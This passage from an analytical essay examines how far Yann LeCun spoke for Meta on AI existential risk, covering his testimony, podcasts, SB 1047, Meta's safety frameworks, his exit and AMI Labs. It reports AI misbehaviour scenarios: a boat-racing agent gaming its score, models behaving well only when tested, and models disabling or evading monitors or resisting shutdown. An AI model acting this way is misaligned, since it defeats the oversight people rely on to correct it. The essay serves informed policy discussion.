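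He also told Fridman that many doomers "don't think that people are fundamentally good", or don't trust institutions to make them behave. But someone can believe that nearly everyone is good and still worry about misuse. If one in a million of those 700 million weekly users wanted to commit mass murder, that would be 700 people. The worry that machines will pursue the wrong objective has little to do with whether people are good. LeCun himself would not trust a few companies with everyone's information, even if they meant well.

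He also had a commercial explanation for the warnings. In 2023 he claimed that the companies asking for licences wanted to suppress competition from open models, Fortune reported. He made the same point in a satirical post about the invention of the ballpoint pen, which Fridman read out on the podcast. In the post, a pencil tycoon warns that ink is dangerous because nobody can erase it, and says pen makers should need a licence. The suspicion is reasonable when applied to companies, since a large one can afford a licensing process that might ruin a small one, but it doesn't explain why university researchers such as Bengio and Russell agree with the warnings.

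By October 2026 he was emphasizing ideology more. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into reducing AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said that "paranoia" led its followers in AI labs to make bad decisions. He also called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities aligned with EA. Amodei denies being an EA adherent, and Anthropic says its employees have a wide range of views.

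In the same interview, LeCun said that company leaders who warn that AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This weakens his commercial explanation for the warnings. A company might accept bad publicity to get rules that hurt its rivals, but it is simpler to suppose that its leader sincerely believes in the danger. Some staff at leading labs evidently believe in it too, since Forlini says some have reportedly sought counselling because they fear what their work could do. In earlier Threads posts reported by The Decoder, LeCun had allowed for both possibilities, accusing Amodei of dishonesty but suggesting a "huge superiority complex" as an alternative.

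We can't judge from these explanations whether the warnings are correct. Amodei could be deluded about his importance and still be right about biological weapons, and Russell's coffee robot has the same reason to press the button no matter who describes it. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for a claim. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so it is fair to ask what the company gains from being believed. Hong and colleagues published how many people completed each task, and readers can judge those numbers without knowing the researchers' politics. LeCun's motives deserve the same scrutiny, because when he argued for open models to Fridman, he worked for a company that released them.

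## How far did he speak for Meta?

LeCun advised Meta on AI strategy and often explained its decisions in public, but he did not set its policy. His arguments about existential risk were his own. Meta's executives agreed with many of them, though they also had reasons of their own to do so. In 2024 and 2025 the company also made safety commitments that are hard to reconcile with things he had told Lex Fridman.

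### What he had the power to decide

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun said he had run FAIR for three and a half years before becoming chief scientist. By 2022 Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes were running it. He spent his time thinking about strategy and leading his own small research group, which he had been too busy to do as director. As a vice president he had "a pretty good vision of what goes on", he said, but he took no part in decisions about things like content moderation.

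LeCun couldn't even decide the lab's name alone. When Facebook became Meta, the F in FAIR no longer stood for anything. He wanted it to mean "fundamental", but told Fridman that the company's brand people were deciding and had been hesitating for a while. The lab did become Fundamental AI Research.

Before the reorganisation of 2025, LeCun reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, who reported to Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so nobody at Meta can overrule him on whether to release a model. In February 2022 Zuckerberg put Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, in charge of all the company's policy work, including its dealings with governments. Neither Clegg nor Joel Kaplan, who took over from him in early 2025, worked for LeCun.

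### Before the Senate

LeCun spoke most clearly for Meta on 19 September 2023, when he testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies". He described his job as setting directions for research, advising on AI strategy and providing "thought leadership". But he wrote much of the statement as "we", explaining what Meta believed about open AI, how it checked its products for privacy problems and bias, and why it had joined the White House's voluntary safety commitments.

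Meta's staff probably helped to write LeCun's statement. Six days earlier, Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, had told another group of senators that talented people "want to build new things here" and that this helped American competitiveness. LeCun used the same words, and both men predicted in very similar sentences that the United States would benefit over time. The overlap suggests a common draft or editor, but it doesn't show which man had the ideas first.

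LeCun did not mention extinction in the prepared statement, although he had debated it in Toronto that June. He was also milder than usual about LLMs, writing that they had "limited abilities to reason" and that their success had surprised him. In unscripted answers that afternoon, he said LLMs were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of reasoning". Meta had released Llama 2 two months earlier, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the written version.

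The questions and answers are in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta could support his bill requiring companies to test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun said the bill's principles matched his own thinking and Meta's, but he didn't know the details and offered to put Wyden in touch with the people at Meta who dealt with legislation. He made similar offers when senators asked how the government should account for its use of AI and whether online platforms should lose their legal protection for what users post. When asked about the European Union's planned AI law, he said his knowledge was "too superficial" for him to comment further. When the committee later sent written questions, Meta Platforms replied in January 2024.

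These are the answers of a scientist Meta had sent to explain the technology, and they would be very odd coming from the person in charge of its AI policy.

He was much more definite about open models. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun described what he was arguing for "personally and also Meta's policy". He said that governments should neither require openness nor regulate it out of existence, and that making the basic technology open was the way to make it safe. His prepared statement added that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He was speaking for Meta on this subject, because he said so, under his Meta title, in a statement the company had very likely reviewed.

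He also gave the senators Meta's account of how it had released its models. He said Meta had vetted the researchers who could download the first version of Llama, but he did not mention that the model's weights had leaked online within about a week. For Llama 2, he said, the company had removed the most toxic material from the training data, had a separate group spend thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and let hackers at the Def Con conference try too. He told the senators that Meta had "an entire group called Responsible AI" for this kind of work, but he had no power to guarantee that Meta's safeguards would last. Two months later the company broke up that group and moved most of its members to other teams.

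Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, came closest to raising existential risk. Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, had described an AI system that learned to score points by crashing a boat instead of racing it. Warner compared this to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and asked whether companies alone should decide if their models were safe. LeCun replied, "that's why we have regulations", and gave driver assistance and medical imaging as examples of products that need regulation. He didn't address the HAL comparison, but he did say that good people with AI outnumbered bad people with AI. He also said he had been working "personally" on objective-driven AI, his main answer to the control problem, so even at an official hearing he presented it as his own research and not as a Meta plan.

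The French government also appointed LeCun to its committee on generative AI in September 2023, and he briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI in December 2024. But Clegg usually spoke for Meta when governments wanted promises from the company. He attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British government quoted him, not LeCun, when it announced Meta's safety commitments in May 2024.

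### His posts and Meta's reaction to them

LeCun's social media posts are the weakest evidence of Meta's position. In October 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. All three companies had joined the same White House commitments as Meta three months earlier. A corporate press office would be very unlikely to write this about companies with which it was negotiating common rules.

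Some of LeCun's posts went against Meta's interests. In early 2025 he criticised the Trump administration's treatment of American science while Zuckerberg was working to improve the company's relations with the president. Anyone who treats LeCun's posts about extinction as company policy needs a reason to treat them differently from these.

Meta has occasionally distanced itself from him. In June 2020, LeCun argued on Twitter with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru about where bias in AI comes from. Jérôme Pesenti, who then led AI at Facebook, publicly apologised to Gebru for how the conversation had escalated. The apology was for LeCun's manner in one argument, and it did not stop him from posting.

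There is no good evidence that Meta tried to restrain LeCun on existential risk. It had little reason to, since a company selling AI benefits when a famous scientist says that AI will not kill everyone. His opinion of LLMs was more awkward for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on them. He kept calling them a dead end for human-level AI, and after leaving he said that some people at the company would have preferred him not to.

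Meta also used his reputation from early on. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Zuckerberg had invited Elon Musk to dinner in November 2014 to convince Musk that he was wrong about the dangers of AI. LeCun was one of the researchers at the table. Musk was not persuaded. The story suggests that Zuckerberg already rejected the warnings less than a year after LeCun joined, and that he thought LeCun could help him argue against them.

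### When a podcast guest says "we"

LeCun's podcast appearances fall somewhere between his Senate testimony and his social media posts in how far he spoke for Meta. Lex Fridman introduced him as Meta's chief AI scientist on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, and for part of the interview LeCun answered like a company executive. Fridman asked how Meta could make money from models it gave away. LeCun said the company earns its money from advertising and from businesses that pay for services, such as a small pizza restaurant that might pay for an LLM to take orders on WhatsApp. He said Meta had to build the model for its own users anyway, so it lost little by publishing it. Outsiders would suggest improvements, and if one of them built something Meta's customers wanted, "we can just buy it from them".

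That "we" means Meta, and the explanation is sensible. But it differs from the argument he had made a few minutes earlier, that open models protect democracy from a handful of powerful companies. Both arguments supported the same policy in 2024, but they might not always do so. If giving away a model began to cost Meta more than it gained, the company would lose its commercial reason to do it, even though the democratic argument would be just as strong. A listener who heard him make both arguments within an hour could easily mistake Meta's business decision for a commitment of principle.

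LeCun also told Fridman that he talked to the French government "quite a bit". He didn't say whether he spoke as a French scientist or as a vice president of Meta, and the officials may not have been able to separate the two roles.

He used "we" differently in the 2022 interview. When Fridman mentioned claims that Facebook was harmful, even evil, LeCun said this was "not the company we know when we work inside". He cited academic studies, which he said Facebook had not funded, to argue that the social network did not make people more politically polarised. In the same answer he said that he had no part in content decisions, so he was defending the company as a loyal and fairly well-informed employee rather than as someone who had made those decisions.

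His claims about extinction had even less to do with company business. His job did not require him to have a view on whether a superintelligent machine would want to dominate people, and he had published his main argument on the subject with a neuroscientist who did not work for Facebook.

### Comparing what they said

The table compares LeCun's statements with Meta's up to mid-2025. SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

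| Subject | LeCun | Meta | Did they agree? | Who spoke first? | Evidence that he influenced Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | June 2023: about as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity | July 2023: the warnings are about models that don't exist | Mostly | LeCun in 2023, but Zuckerberg had attacked doomsday talk in 2017 | None that is direct |
| LLMs | September 2023: they can't reason or plan | July 2023: they are "quite stupid". January 2024: Meta will build general intelligence | On their weaknesses, but not on strategy | LeCun | Perhaps on how Meta described them |
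| Open release | January 2022: research has to be open. September 2023: so does basic AI, but not every model | July 2023: Llama 2 published. July 2024: Zuckerberg's open letter in favour of open models | Yes | LeCun, on research | His own account, for research only |
| Regulation | September 2023: regulate products. June 2024: opposed SB 1047 | November 2023: warned against premature rules. June 2024: opposed SB 1047 | Yes | Apparently LeCun, on SB 1047 | None |
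| Safety thresholds | March 2024: AI needs no specific safety provisions | May 2024: promised to set thresholds. February 2025: published them | No | LeCun | None, and Meta did something different |
| Loss of control | March 2024: engineers will manage it | February 2025: left out of its list of catastrophes | Roughly | LeCun | None that is direct |

On extinction, Clegg sounded like LeCun but claimed less. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’*, quotes him telling the BBC that many of the warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist". That leaves open whether such models would be dangerous once they existed, whereas LeCun thought they would exist one day and that people would control them. Taylor also mentions that one of the "godfathers" of AI had called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". This was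 LeCun, speaking to reporters the month before, so his 2023 dismissal came before Clegg's.

But the idea had been around at the company for years. In July 2017 Zuckerberg said in a live Facebook video that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were being rather irresponsible. LeCun had been running FAIR for more than three years by then and may have helped to convince him of that. Equally, Zuckerberg may have thought so already, since he was an optimistic founder of a technology company.

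By November 2023 Clegg was comparing fears about AI to old "moral panics" over radio, video games and the bicycle, as Hogg reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (2023). He also described a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo each other's theories of disaster. LeCun made a similar comparison to past panics when he recommended the Pessimist Archive to Fridman four months later. Either man could have borrowed the comparison from the other, or from the many people who had used it before them.

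Clegg's description of LLMs is better evidence of LeCun's influence. He called them "vast textual databases" that acted like "great gigantic auto-fill tools" and had no autonomous intelligence. Clegg is a career politician, so he must have learned this from somebody technical. LeCun was Meta's most prominent scientist and had been saying similar things for months. Some of Clegg's language may well have come from LeCun or his colleagues, though nobody has published a briefing note or email that proves it.

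If LeCun did teach Meta's executives to be scornful about LLMs, it had little effect on how they spent the company's money. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, a term that LeCun rejects, and that it would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors by the end of the year. LeCun thought LLMs were useful products, so he could support some of this spending. But Meta kept building larger versions of a technology that he, its chief AI scientist, said would never reach the stated goal. He and the company disagreed about strategy, the subject on which he was supposed to advise it.

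### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its later versions, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down any model still under their control. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

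Meta opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that June, arguing that SB 1047 would endanger open models, make AI less safe and rely on standards that did not yet exist. LeCun attacked the bill on social media the same month, apparently some weeks before the letter. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI but not its development, much as he had told Warner. He also wrote that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

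LeCun and Meta both opposed the bill, but Meta did not need his reason to do so. A company can believe that AI might kill everyone and still object to a state law that makes it liable. OpenAI also opposed the bill, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction.

This is why agreement is such poor evidence of influence. In terms of odds,

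$$\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(\text{not }I\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid I)}{P(A\mid \text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}$$

where *I* means that LeCun influenced the policy and *A* means that he and Meta agreed. Suppose one starts at even odds. If Meta would have opposed SB 1047 with a probability of 0.99 under his influence and 0.95 without it, their agreement raises the probability that he influenced the company from 50 per cent to about 51. The numbers are invented, but a large developer of open models was nearly certain to oppose this bill whatever its chief AI scientist thought. Agreement tells an observer more when the company does something its rivals don't.

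### Meta's safety commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies agreed to measure the severe risks of their most advanced models and to say which levels of risk would be intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those levels. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

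About ten weeks earlier, LeCun had told Fridman that AI needed no specific safety provisions. A company that believed this would have little reason to set thresholds. Clegg came closer to LeCun's usual themes in his comment on the Seoul commitments, where he praised Llama 3 and said that "democratizing access" was essential. But LeCun had given no sign of wanting the commitments themselves.

Meta (2025) adopted its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in Paris. It defines catastrophic outcomes in only two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, as the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* notes. There are six outcomes in all:

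- an AI system breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help
- an AI system finds critical, unknown flaws in widely used software and reliably exploits them
- fraud and scams on a large scale cause widespread economic damage
- people with little or moderate skill gain access to known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people gain access to biological weapons as harmful as the worst known agents
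- highly skilled people develop biological weapons with new capabilities

The list has no separate outcome for loss of human control, in which a machine pursues a goal of its own against its makers' wishes. In the first two cases a machine does the damaging work by itself, but the framework treats this as a capability that an attacker could use. Meta listed loss of control only in a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

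For each outcome, Meta would work out how an attacker might bring it about, then test whether a model helped. In 9to5Mac's summary of the two highest risk levels, a "high risk" model would make an attack easier, but not reliably, and a "critical risk" model could lead to a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent in the planned release setting. Meta said it would keep a high-risk model inside the company until it had reduced the danger, and would stop developing a critical-risk one.

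The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release as a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned so hard for open AI. But it pointed out that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set such thresholds and was not acting entirely by choice. The forum post criticised the framework because it gave no details of how Meta would assess the risks.

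Half of the list concerns chemical and biological weapons, which is the clearest sign that LeCun was not writing the policy. Less than a year earlier, he had told Fridman that an LLM "doesn't help" anyone build such a weapon. This only partly contradicts the policy, because he was talking about the models of early 2024 and Meta was planning for stronger ones. But he had offered his claim as a reason for people to stop worrying about the risk, and Meta drew up tests and rules for it.

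Other parts of the framework are much closer to his views. Meta counted an outcome only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools, such as textbooks and widely available AI models. LeCun used the same kind of baseline when he compared LLMs with search engines. Many defenders of open models reason this way, so Meta's lawyers and policy staff could have adopted this reasoning without his influence.

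Meta's omission of loss of control is more interesting, because it set the company apart. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered models that could act autonomously. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework a day after Meta's and discussed AI systems that might deliberately deceive their makers. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Meta would have left the subject out with a probability of 0.6 if LeCun had influenced the framework, and 0.3 if he hadn't. Starting from even odds, the omission would then raise the probability that he influenced it to two-thirds.

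Meta's staff might also have left out loss of human control because it is hard to test, even if they had never heard LeCun's argument about orangutans. Meta wanted to include outcomes for which it could describe a plausible chain of events and simulate the threat. Testing whether a model helps someone hack a network is fairly easy, but testing whether it would escape human control is not.

### Where he probably did change the company

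The best evidence of his influence is the openness of FAIR's research. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that when he set up the lab, he had to explain to Facebook's leaders what fundamental research was, how it could work inside a company and why it "needs to be open". They let him build the lab that way. FAIR published its papers and released tools such as PyTorch, which researchers worldwide use to build neural networks. This is LeCun's own account, but the lab's record supports it, and as founding director he had the authority to make its research open.

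He also had Zuckerberg's attention at the time. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg read some of his papers before hiring him and put a lot of effort into AI for at least a year after FAIR began.

Giving away the weights of an LLM that was very expensive to train is a bigger step than publishing research, but FAIR's habit of publishing must have made it easier. Researchers there built the first Llama, and people who had published everything for ten years would naturally want to publish this too. LeCun supported the release of Llama 2 and defended it before the Senate. But he had stopped running the lab five years earlier, and Zuckerberg had his own reasons for the release.

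In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg gave several reasons for publishing Meta's AI models that did not depend on any opinion about existential risk. He recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so it lost less revenue by publishing them than OpenAI would. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by sharing its designs for servers and data centres, because suppliers then adopted them as a standard.

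The part of the letter about safety closely resembles LeCun's arguments. Zuckerberg wrote that anyone judging a model's dangers should start by comparing it with what people can already find through a search engine. He expected large institutions with a lot of computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check, which is very close to LeCun's idea of AI police. LeCun had made both points to Fridman four months before. Zuckerberg also mentioned the fear that a model might copy itself or pursue its goals at humanity's expense, and answered that open models should be safer because more people could examine them. He did not use LeCun's argument that machines have no drive to dominate.

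## What did his departure from Meta show?

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after a quarrel about research and LLMs. Nothing that he, the company or unnamed insiders have said about his departure suggests that he and Meta disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI. He still dismisses that risk, while Meta now includes loss of human control among the catastrophes it tests for and keeps its best models closed.

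### From Llama 4 to the resignation

The trouble began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. Developers soon noticed that Meta had entered a special chat version on a popular leaderboard, not the model they could download. Some people also accused the company of training Llama 4 on test questions. A Meta AI executive posted a reply at the time, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026).

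In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That confirms the complaint about the leaderboard but not the one about test questions. According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had had almost no involvement in Meta's LLMs since the original Llama, so he was describing other people's work. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

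Zuckerberg then hired new AI leaders from outside Meta. *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta spent $14.3 billion in June on a stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR. On 25 July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the unit's chief scientist. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR and said publicly that his role had not changed. His formal role was the same, but someone else now set the scientific direction for the models Meta cared about most.

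Five days later Zuckerberg, LeCun's chief executive, published a short Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view of how close superintelligence was. In 2024 LeCun had written on X that researchers needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people.

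Zuckerberg also wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might publish less. But Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not publish a model if a change in its abilities made publishing it irresponsible. Other parts of the memo resembled LeCun's views. Zuckerberg expected smart glasses to become people's main computers, and he objected to companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally.

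After the restructuring, LeCun reported to Wang instead of Chris Cox, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR, but spared the new lab that Wang had set up to build the company's most advanced models. The Financial Times reported on 11 November that LeCun planned to leave, and he confirmed it on LinkedIn about a week later.

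His announcement was friendly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports that he called founding FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement and promised Meta would be a partner in his new company. He thanked Zuckerberg, Cox and two other senior executives for their support, but not Wang.

The appointments, the memo, the job cuts and the announcement are matters of record, and LeCun has discussed his new boss in public. The evidence for what went on inside the company is weaker. Bloomberg reported that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on new projects and recruits. Unnamed insiders said that Meta had tightened its control over what FAIR researchers could publish, and that LeCun had been thinking of leaving since the middle of the year. The job cuts make the report about money easier to believe. The claim about publishing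 matters more here, because open research was his clearest mark on the company, but no named source has made it.

### What was the quarrel about?

LeCun made two complaints to the Financial Times, one about who directed his work and one about where the work was going. On the first, he said, "You don't tell a researcher what to do ..." He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", though a fast learner, and said Wang did not know how people do research or what would put a researcher off.

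His complaint about direction went back further. He said FAIR had produced many new ideas that the product teams should have used, but those teams had stuck to safe and proven ones and fallen behind. He described the people Meta had hired in 2025 as "completely LLM-pilled" and said staying had become "politically difficult".

He also said he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would like him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He did not say that anybody had ordered him to be quiet. The words "I'm sure" and "perhaps" indicate that he was guessing what his colleagues thought. It was a reasonable guess, since Meta was offering recruits as much as $100 million to work on the technology he was disparaging.

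Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) also took the quarrel to be about the future of AI, but argued that LeCun had missed the point. It argued that Meta's talk of superintelligence was mostly marketing, and that the company had to get good at LLMs because every large technology company now needs them. An executive could therefore have fully agreed with LeCun about LLMs and still moved money away from FAIR. This explains Meta's spending better than it explains Zuckerberg's memo, which reads as sincere.

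Politics may have played some part in LeCun's departure. According to The Decoder, people reportedly saw a widening rift between LeCun, who criticised the Trump administration, and Zuckerberg, who supported parts of its economic policy. Neither man has given this as a reason.

None of these accounts mentions existential risk. The omission matters because LeCun was openly critical of Meta. In one interview he said that the company had published misleading results and that his boss didn't understand research. If Meta had pressed him to play down the danger of extinction, or to stop talking about it, that interview would have been a good opportunity to say so. But people don't quarrel about things they agree on, so the omission fits equally well with Meta being happy with his opinion and never needing to press him.

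The dispute about LLMs matters for existential risk, even if nobody at Meta argued about it. LeCun regards LLMs as intrinsically unsafe. If his former colleagues are right that LLMs can lead to superintelligence, then by his own account nobody will be able to properly control the first superintelligent machines. He can be calm about extinction only because he thinks LLMs won't lead to superintelligence.

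### AMI Labs

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is trying to build the kind of system he had described on podcasts for years, one that has a world model and persistent memory and can plan. The company is starting from V-JEPA, a design trained on video that he and his colleagues developed at Meta. He told the Financial Times that early "baby" versions should be ready within a year and full-scale systems a few years later, but acknowledged that there might be an obstacle nobody had seen yet.

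LeCun is AMI's executive chairman. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, which will get first access to AMI's models. LeCun said he was too disorganised and too old to run a company from day to day. Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that AMI would have its headquarters in Paris and hoped to raise €500 million, then about $586 million. By June 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) described AMI as a $1 billion startup and remarked that LeCun was now selling the alternative to the technology he criticised.

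Meta is a partner but not an investor, Smith reported. LeCun said he was working outside the company because the technology would have uses in industries that Meta had no interest in. The arrangement suggests that Meta thought his research might be useful but no longer wanted to pay for it. It also means that he hasn't fully separated from Meta, though his remarks about Wang don't suggest that the partnership has made him cautious.

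### Did he change his mind once he was free?

A change of employer is a rough test of whether a job was shaping someone's opinions, and LeCun's public view of AI existential risk did not change after he left Meta. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, left Google in the spring of 2023 and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In October 2026, nine months after leaving Meta, LeCun told Fortune that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. In Seoul later that month, he again rejected the idea of an AI takeover, in reply to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose warnings had led to talk of slowing development, according to 박.

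LeCun kept dismissing the risk of extinction without a Meta salary, which is good evidence that the opinion was his own. His departure was not a clean test, though, because he still has a commercial interest in that view, which suits AMI Labs, the company he chairs, at least as well as it suited Meta. AMI hopes to sell machines that plan and act by themselves, and he would gain little by telling investors and regulators that such machines might end humanity.

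The test works much better for his claims about LLMs, because leaving Meta reversed his interest in making them. Calling LLMs a dead end embarrassed Meta when he worked there, but it is close to a sales pitch for AMI. He made the claim in both jobs, and repeated it to the New York Times within a month of leaving Meta, in an interview that NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises. That he criticised LLMs when it did him no good is evidence against the suspicion that he does so now to help his company.

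This is also indirect evidence about his views on extinction, because someone who contradicts his employer about its most expensive project is less likely than most people to be repeating its line on another subject. In Seoul he even said that fine-tuning can stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers, which weakens his own sales pitch for a safer alternative.

Money aside, changing his mind would have been embarrassing whoever employed him, which could also explain his consistency. He had defended the same position in public since at least 2019, often rudely, against two friends with whom he shared a Turing Award. Even if he was sincere, that would not show he was right, and leaving Meta gave him no new evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

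### Meta's safety policy without him

On 8 April 2026, just over three months after LeCun left, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta called the new version more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The table compares the two.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |
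| Which outcomes count as new | Those that people cannot achieve with existing tools | Those that people cannot achieve with existing tools *other than general-purpose AI* |
| Critical risk | "Stop development" until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High risk | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
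| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | One of several options |

The biggest change, and the one LeCun would have had most reason to oppose, concerned loss of control. In 2025 Meta said it was concentrating on urgent dangers instead of "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. In 2026 it defined loss of control as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, with no realistic way to regain that power. This is narrower than existential risk, because people might lose control of one important system and keep control of the future. But Meta added that it assumes such a loss would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, since no one can realistically expect a system to keep behaving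 as intended.

Meta looks for the failure of two safeguards that people have today, rather than trying to list the ways an uncontrolled machine might do damage. The first is the ability to judge a system before releasing it, which could fail if AI research sped up until new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if a model behaved well only when it knew it was being tested. The second is the ability to monitor a system in use, which could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to avoid them to accomplish its objectives.

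None of these scenarios requires a machine that wants to dominate. They are much closer to Russell's coffee robot. They also cast doubt on LeCun's belief that engineers will find and correct mistakes, because they can't correct mistakes they can't see. Meta has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, covering "acquiescence to shutdown" and the absence of coercive power-seeking. A company that shared LeCun's confidence about machines' motives would have less reason to check for either.

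Meta has changed what counts as new in its framework. Under the 2025 wording, if a rival's model had already made some kind of attack possible, Meta could have argued that the outcome was no longer new and dropped it from the framework. It can't argue that now, because the comparison excludes general-purpose AI. The change brings Meta closer to LeCun's comparison of LLMs with a search engine, although he used it to argue that LLMs added nothing and Meta uses a similar baseline to check whether they do.

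The new framework is looser in some respects. It replaces "stop development" and "do not release" with instructions to proceed with safeguards. The practical difference is smaller than those phrases suggest, because the old version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta had said it would pause development while it investigated a model that seemed to reach the critical level, and it now has to judge for itself what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. The chief AI officer can approve a release, a power LeCun never had, so Wang may decide whether models from his own organisation are safe enough.

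Meta added loss of control to its framework after LeCun left, but the law would probably have made it deal with the subject even if he had stayed. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill that LeCun and Meta had fought in 2024. Since January 2026 the law has required large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists loss of control, though Meta refused to sign it. The timing of Meta's change is therefore consistent with LeCun having kept loss of control out of the first framework, but doesn't establish that he did.

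LeCun could also have accepted Meta's conclusion about its own model. The company tested Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's unit, for the ability to act in ways that would be hard to control, and concluded that it lacked the necessary autonomy. LeCun says much the same about all current AI, though he and Meta differ over whether a company needs to keep checking.

### Which models does Meta still publish?

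Meta's release policy has changed more visibly than its opinions about risk. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Since then, Meta has published some models and held back others.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
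| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Open, under a permissive licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| October | Muse Wonder, Meta's most advanced model | Closed |
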